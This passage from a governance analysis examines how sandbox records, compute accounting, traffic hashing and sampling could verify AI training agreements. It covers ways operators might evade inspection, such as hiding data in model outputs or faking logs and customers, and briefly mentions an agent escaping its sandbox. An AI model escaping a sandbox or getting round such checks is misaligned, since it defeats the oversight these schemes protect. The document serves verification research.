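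Ansari also discusses "know your customer" checks, which governments could require of cloud providers as they do of banks. The checks suit training because a few identifiable customers book long jobs, whereas requests to a deployed model are small, numerous and often automated. Sandboxes for agent training also receive millions of tiny requests, but one customer sends them for weeks, so a provider could probably identify that customer from its account totals alone.

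A company that hosts sandboxes has the most detailed view of what the agents do, but it can't see the model. It could notice eight attempts at the same task, repeated for a month, but not whether the model's weights were being updated, which is what would make this training. The GPU provider might detect the training process without knowing that its data came from sandboxes. Someone with authority over both companies could compare their timestamps to look for a connection. Neither company has much reason to volunteer these records, since the customer pays both.

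An assessor inside a lab is best placed to find out directly whether sandboxes are used for training, because the orchestrator records which program requested each sandbox and the storage logs show whether a learner read the results. But the lab decides which systems the assessor can open, and the assessor may not know that a separate cluster exists. Employees could help, and Baker and colleagues list those likely to know about an undeclared use of a cluster, including the staff who manage it. They propose that employees make regular, equally long visits to an office secured by the verifier, so that a whistleblower's visit looks like everyone else's. There, employees could check the company's declarations about their own work. An engineer who maintains the orchestrator would know at once if the company declared 50,000 sandboxes a day but ran 3 million.

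### How verification schemes treat ordinary processors

An international inspector would have whatever access an agreement grants, which in the published schemes is mostly access to AI chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are concerned that an operator could disguise training without losing much performance, for example by running it 20% slower. They propose matching activity to signatures of approved work. The operator runs its usual permitted workloads while an inspector reads the code to confirm what they are, records measurements such as power draw and network activity, and fits a classifier to those measurements. After that, the code can stay private as long as the measurements keep matching. If they drift, or the operator changes its main workloads, the inspector reads the code again. Kimpson's monitor does something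 similar with one GPU's supply current.

This scheme leaves out sandbox hosts. To limit the burden, Scher and Thiergart exclude chips that couldn't support a large training run, and they expect the definitions in current US export controls to exclude most CPUs. They would also point security cameras at the AI chips. These choices make sense for the large pretraining runs they want to detect, but would need to be reconsidered in an agreement that covered agent training.

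The inspector could add sandbox measurements to the signature, such as the number of sandboxes per thousand user requests and how long they last. A hidden training run would raise the first number, especially if it graded its rollouts in fresh sandboxes as Amazon does. But ordinary improvements to the agent would also change both measurements, and the inspector might have to re-examine the code after each change, which is the access operators least want to give.

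Baker and colleagues have a broader design. They want to establish that an operator's declared uses of AI chips are accurate and permitted, that its known data centers have no undeclared uses, and that it has no hidden ones. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do the whole job:

- security features inside the chips
- taps on the network between chips
- external sensors, such as power meters, combined with re-running some of the declared work
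- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They cover activity that uses thousands of high-end chips for months. Most of the agent training runs that Amazon measured used 16 GPUs each, which would be far too small to qualify.

The technical layers depend on compute accounting, which compares the chip-hours available with the chip-hours that declared work can explain. One version uses

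chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × expected utilization).

Baker and colleagues compare AI chips with other resources that a verifier might track, namely data, algorithms, staff, electricity and water, but not CPUs. They say that CPUs in AI clusters would need the same security features as the AI chips. Agents' commands already run on CPUs, which Baker and colleagues also mention as a place to move non-AI work so that the verifier wouldn't have to check it.

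The formula can also make honest agent training look suspicious, because it assumes that an operator uses its chips efficiently. Suppose 100 learner GPUs run for a day, which is 2,400 chip-hours, and wait for rollouts 74% of the time, as in one of Chen and colleagues' runs. The declared operations would account for at most about 624 chip-hours, leaving at least 1,776 that would look like hidden computation. Sandbox records could show which slow rollouts the learner was waiting for, and a power sensor could confirm that the GPUs were idle at those times. A developer whose honest training looked suspicious would want the verifier to see its sandbox records, so resolving these cases may be the easiest way to introduce the records into an agreement.

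A verifier can check declared training by repeating random pieces of the run on a trusted computer and comparing the results with the declared ones. To make a training history harder to forge, the verifier can also require that the data be used in a random order. Baker and colleagues point out that this doesn't fit reinforcement learning, where the model generates the data as it trains, and suggest verifying how the data was generated. For a coding agent, a verifier could start a sandbox from the declared image, apply the agent's declared patch, run the tests and compare the result with the declared score. At the speeds that Du and colleagues measured, 3,000 of these checks would take roughly a day of sandbox time, or an hour on 24 sandboxes. A few honestly declared scores would still fail to match, since some tests depend on network access or timing.

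### Schemes that record the traffic

Other designs rely less on chip measurements and more on what leaves a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing a device on every link between a data center and the outside world. The device computes hashes of all the traffic, which are short codes that identify data without revealing it. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Months later, the verifier can pick some hashes at random and require the operator to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared computation produces it.

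Cankaya and colleagues designed their device for services with outside customers, and it records only traffic that crosses the site's boundary. It would miss commands to sandboxes in the same data center as the GPUs, where most of DeepSeek's are, but it would record commands to a rented fleet elsewhere. They leave tapping internal links for later work. If an operator secretly trained an agent and then offered it to customers, the device might still expose it, because the declared weights wouldn't reproduce the agent's replies.

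The operator might also try to smuggle data past the device by hiding it in a model's replies. Re-computation can't predict every word exactly, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. At a site with 200,000 GPUs, all serving customers at full speed, that adds up to 40 megabits per second, enough to send a one-terabyte model in under three days. Agent training data is much smaller, and the successful trajectories that Nebius collected, at about 7 gigabytes, would take less than half an hour. Making the computation more predictable would shrink the channel, and Cankaya and colleagues cite recent progress toward this.

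*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, makes this leftover room the main quantity to measure. All traffic from the operator's isolated machines passes through a device owned by the verifier. The operator must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts a randomly chosen output well. The better the prediction, the less capacity remains to send out the results of undeclared work. The abstract doesn't mention processor servers, tool calls or sandboxes. The method could cover them if the device sat between the GPUs and the sandboxes. The model's commands would then be outputs to predict, and the test results would be recorded inputs.

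Cankaya has since moved in that direction in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that allows for monitored groups of only a few hundred AI chips. Taps at the edge of each group would record orchestration traffic and file transfers along with the model's text. Cankaya doesn't discuss sandboxes, but sandbox servers outside the group would have to communicate through a tap, so the operator would be committed to a record of every command and result. Cankaya says that monitoring training would require either larger groups or taps on much faster links. Under this design, the verifier's access to sandbox traffic would depend on a group boundary that the two sides negotiate for other reasons.

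Ansari includes tool calls and sandboxes, but as ways to control deployed agents. Sandboxing limits what an agent can do, and signing tool calls lets a provider confirm that nobody has altered them. Both rest on technology that vendors already sell. A signature that outsiders could check would be more useful to a verifier, but no vendor offers one yet. Ansari also finds that none of the twenty mechanisms is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself, which is the kind of opponent the treaty schemes are meant to address.

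### Checking a claim that a cluster only serves users

Suppose an operator declares that a cluster of 1,000 GPUs does nothing but run a coding agent for customers. For one day it reports 2 million sessions, each with one sandbox and an average of 60,000 generated tokens. These numbers are invented. For the speed of the GPUs, the verifier uses the 2,000 tokens per second that Cankaya and colleagues assume for each GPU in a large cluster, or 172.8 million tokens a day. The declared sessions would then need

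2,000,000 × 60,000 ÷ 172,800,000 ≈ 694 GPUs working all day.

The verifier compares this with the chip sensors and the orchestrator's creation records.

| | Explained by declared sessions | Observed | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs busy all day | 694 | 820 | 126 |
| Sandboxes created | 2.0 million | 2.6 million | 0.6 million |

The GPU gap is weak evidence by itself. If each GPU produces 1,700 tokens per second, the declared sessions need 817 GPUs and the gap nearly disappears. The sandbox gap doesn't depend on GPU throughput.

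Hidden agent training would fit both gaps. At Amazon's average of about two and a half sandboxes per rollout, 600,000 sandboxes would serve 240,000 rollouts. Generating 60,000 tokens for each rollout would occupy about 83 GPUs, leaving 43 for a learner. That ratio of about 2:1 is well within the range that Chen and colleagues found. But the operator might also have been evaluating its next model, or opening a second sandbox for some sessions to run tests. The verifier therefore has reason to ask the operator about the gaps, but not yet enough evidence to conclude that it hid training.

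A natural next step is to pick sandboxes at random from the creation records and ask for the customer request behind each. Cankaya gives the formula for this kind of sampling. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Here 0.6 million of the 2.6 million sandboxes, or 23%, have no customer. Checking 20 sandboxes at random would have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one of these. A small training run is harder to find. Amazon's runs averaged about 26,000 sandboxes, which would be 1% of this site's daily total, and 300 checks would have a 95% chance of finding a run of that size. If the operator spread the run over ten days, the verifier would need about 3,000 checks over those days for the same chance. The number of checks needed depends on the share of false records, not the size of the fleet,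 so sampling remains practical at large sites.

An operator who expected a verifier to match sandboxes to customer requests could invent customers and log a fake request for each training rollout. A network tap at the site's boundary would help detect this, because requests generated inside the site would not appear in the traffic crossing the boundary. The operator could respond by sending the fake requests from rented machines elsewhere. The verifier would then have to check whether a sample of the customers exist, which is closer to a financial audit than a technical inspection.

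The declaration could also be true and still miss agent training, because a customer might be another developer collecting the agent's trajectories to train its own model.

### Records from the party under inspection

Sampling works only if the creation records are complete, and an operator could delete 600,000 lines from its own log. If the operator sent the verifier a hash of the orchestrator's log every hour, the verifier could detect any later change to the hashed records, but the operator could still write a false log from the start.

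To go unnoticed, a false log has to agree with the site's other records. The 600,000 sandboxes missing from the log would also have loaded images from storage, occupied memory on host machines and sent messages through a gateway. An operator that controls all of these systems could falsify all their records, but it would have to do so consistently, every day, and with the help of the people who run them. The most useful comparisons use records from outside the company, such as a sandbox provider's invoices.

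Many proposals would solve the problem with hardware that the operator can't tamper with. Secure boot, for example, is meant to let a chip run only approved system software. On ordinary processors, similar protections have often failed. Baker and colleagues write that a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a certified security component, in 2020. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind.

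Replacing insecure hardware would cost much less for sandbox hosts than for AI chips. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million GPUs would cost $120 billion, whereas a DSec unit has about 160 host machines. Inspectors could seal those machines or even supply them. The operator could still run hidden sandboxes on other machines, including the CPUs inside its GPU servers, so the inspectors would need some control over what else is in the building.

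Cankaya recommends that researchers largely give up on building complex chips that two rival states would both trust. In the working paper's design, each side brings its own equipment and the two compare results. Glass splitters copy the light in a fiber-optic cable so both sides receive the same signal, and either side can check under a microscope that a splitter is only glass. At DeepSeek's gateway, the operator and the verifier could count the same messages this way. Guards, cameras and occasional inspections would still have to ensure that no cable goes around the splitter.

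Even trustworthy records will contain mismatches. Cankaya warns that if an operator can blame every anomaly on a malfunction, the threat of detection no longer deters cheating, while an agreement that treats every bug as cheating will soon collapse. Sandbox faults, like the undeleted sandboxes in Amazon's stress test, could look like hidden work, so the two sides would have to measure the normal error rate before the agreement starts. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous findings in steps, starting with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, then more intrusive checks and, in extreme cases, a temporary shutdown.

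### Customer code and training secrets

Sandbox records can be more sensitive than chip readings. A power trace reveals almost nothing about a customer, but a coding agent's sandbox may hold the customer's entire code base and passwords. Training sandboxes contain the developer's tasks and graders, which may have been expensive to create. A site that both trains and serves agents may keep the customer data and the training material on the same platform.

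A verifier can learn a lot without reading any of it. The first comparison in the example above needed only counts, start times and durations. To find repeated tasks, the verifier also needs to recognize when two sandboxes start from the same image. The operator could label each image with a code computed from its contents and a secret key. Identical images would get identical codes, but the verifier couldn't use the codes to look up which public project an image contains. An operator could hide repeats by changing one byte in every copy, so the verifier would occasionally have to compare real images.

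That comparison should happen somewhere neither side can steal from. Cankaya proposes an audit room inside the operator's own data center with at least three small, isolated clusters, one each for the operator, the verifier and a third party. Each cluster processes the same evidence, and a result leaves the room only if all of them produce it. The result could be just the hashes of the data that broke a rule. For sandbox evidence, the room would also need CPU servers to re-run the tests.

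Baker and colleagues offer several alternatives to keeping customers' data for long, including deleting it after a few days, letting large customers store their own logs, and accepting small customers' word for what they did. Each option weakens the checks. Fake customers would probably pose as small ones, so Baker and colleagues would check the identities of a sample. Deleting data after a few days would also erase the evidence if a developer saved trajectories and trained on them months later.

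Monitoring equipment is itself a risk to the operator. Baker and colleagues warn that network taps could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage, and recommend simple, open designs that both sides have inspected. The risk matters especially at a gateway like DeepSeek's, which is a security barrier. A splitter that only copies light should add less danger there than a computer in the path of the traffic.

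### What the law requires developers to report

None of the main laws on advanced AI requires a developer to submit data about its training environments. The EU's AI Act comes closest, because it requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. This documentation covers the training methods, the data and how the developer obtained it, the amount of computation, and the energy used. A developer that trained an agent in sandboxes might have to mention them as part of its methods, but the Act doesn't require it to report how many it used, their logs or the tasks inside them.

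The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Under one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that guide its interpretation, training computation includes work to improve a model before release, such as synthetic data generation. On that reading, a generator's inference during agent training should count toward the threshold. Ansari writes that the threshold does not address inference, which is right for customers' use of a finished model. A regulator would then need to separate the two kinds of inference, and sandbox and trajectory records could help.

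The sandboxes' own computation would add little to the total. If each of a DSec unit's 30,000 processor cores performed 100 billion operations a second, a generous estimate, the unit would take about a century to perform 10^25 operations.

A US federal order required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but Ansari notes that the government has revoked it. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold and explicitly counts reinforcement learning toward it. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but requires incident reports within 72 hours. Under either law, a developer could have to report an agent that escaped its sandbox and caused serious harm, but not a training run without incidents,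 however many sandboxes it used. Neither law requires operators to keep orchestrator logs for a set period, so an operator could delete them after a week, leaving a later investigator with little more than bills and employees' memories.
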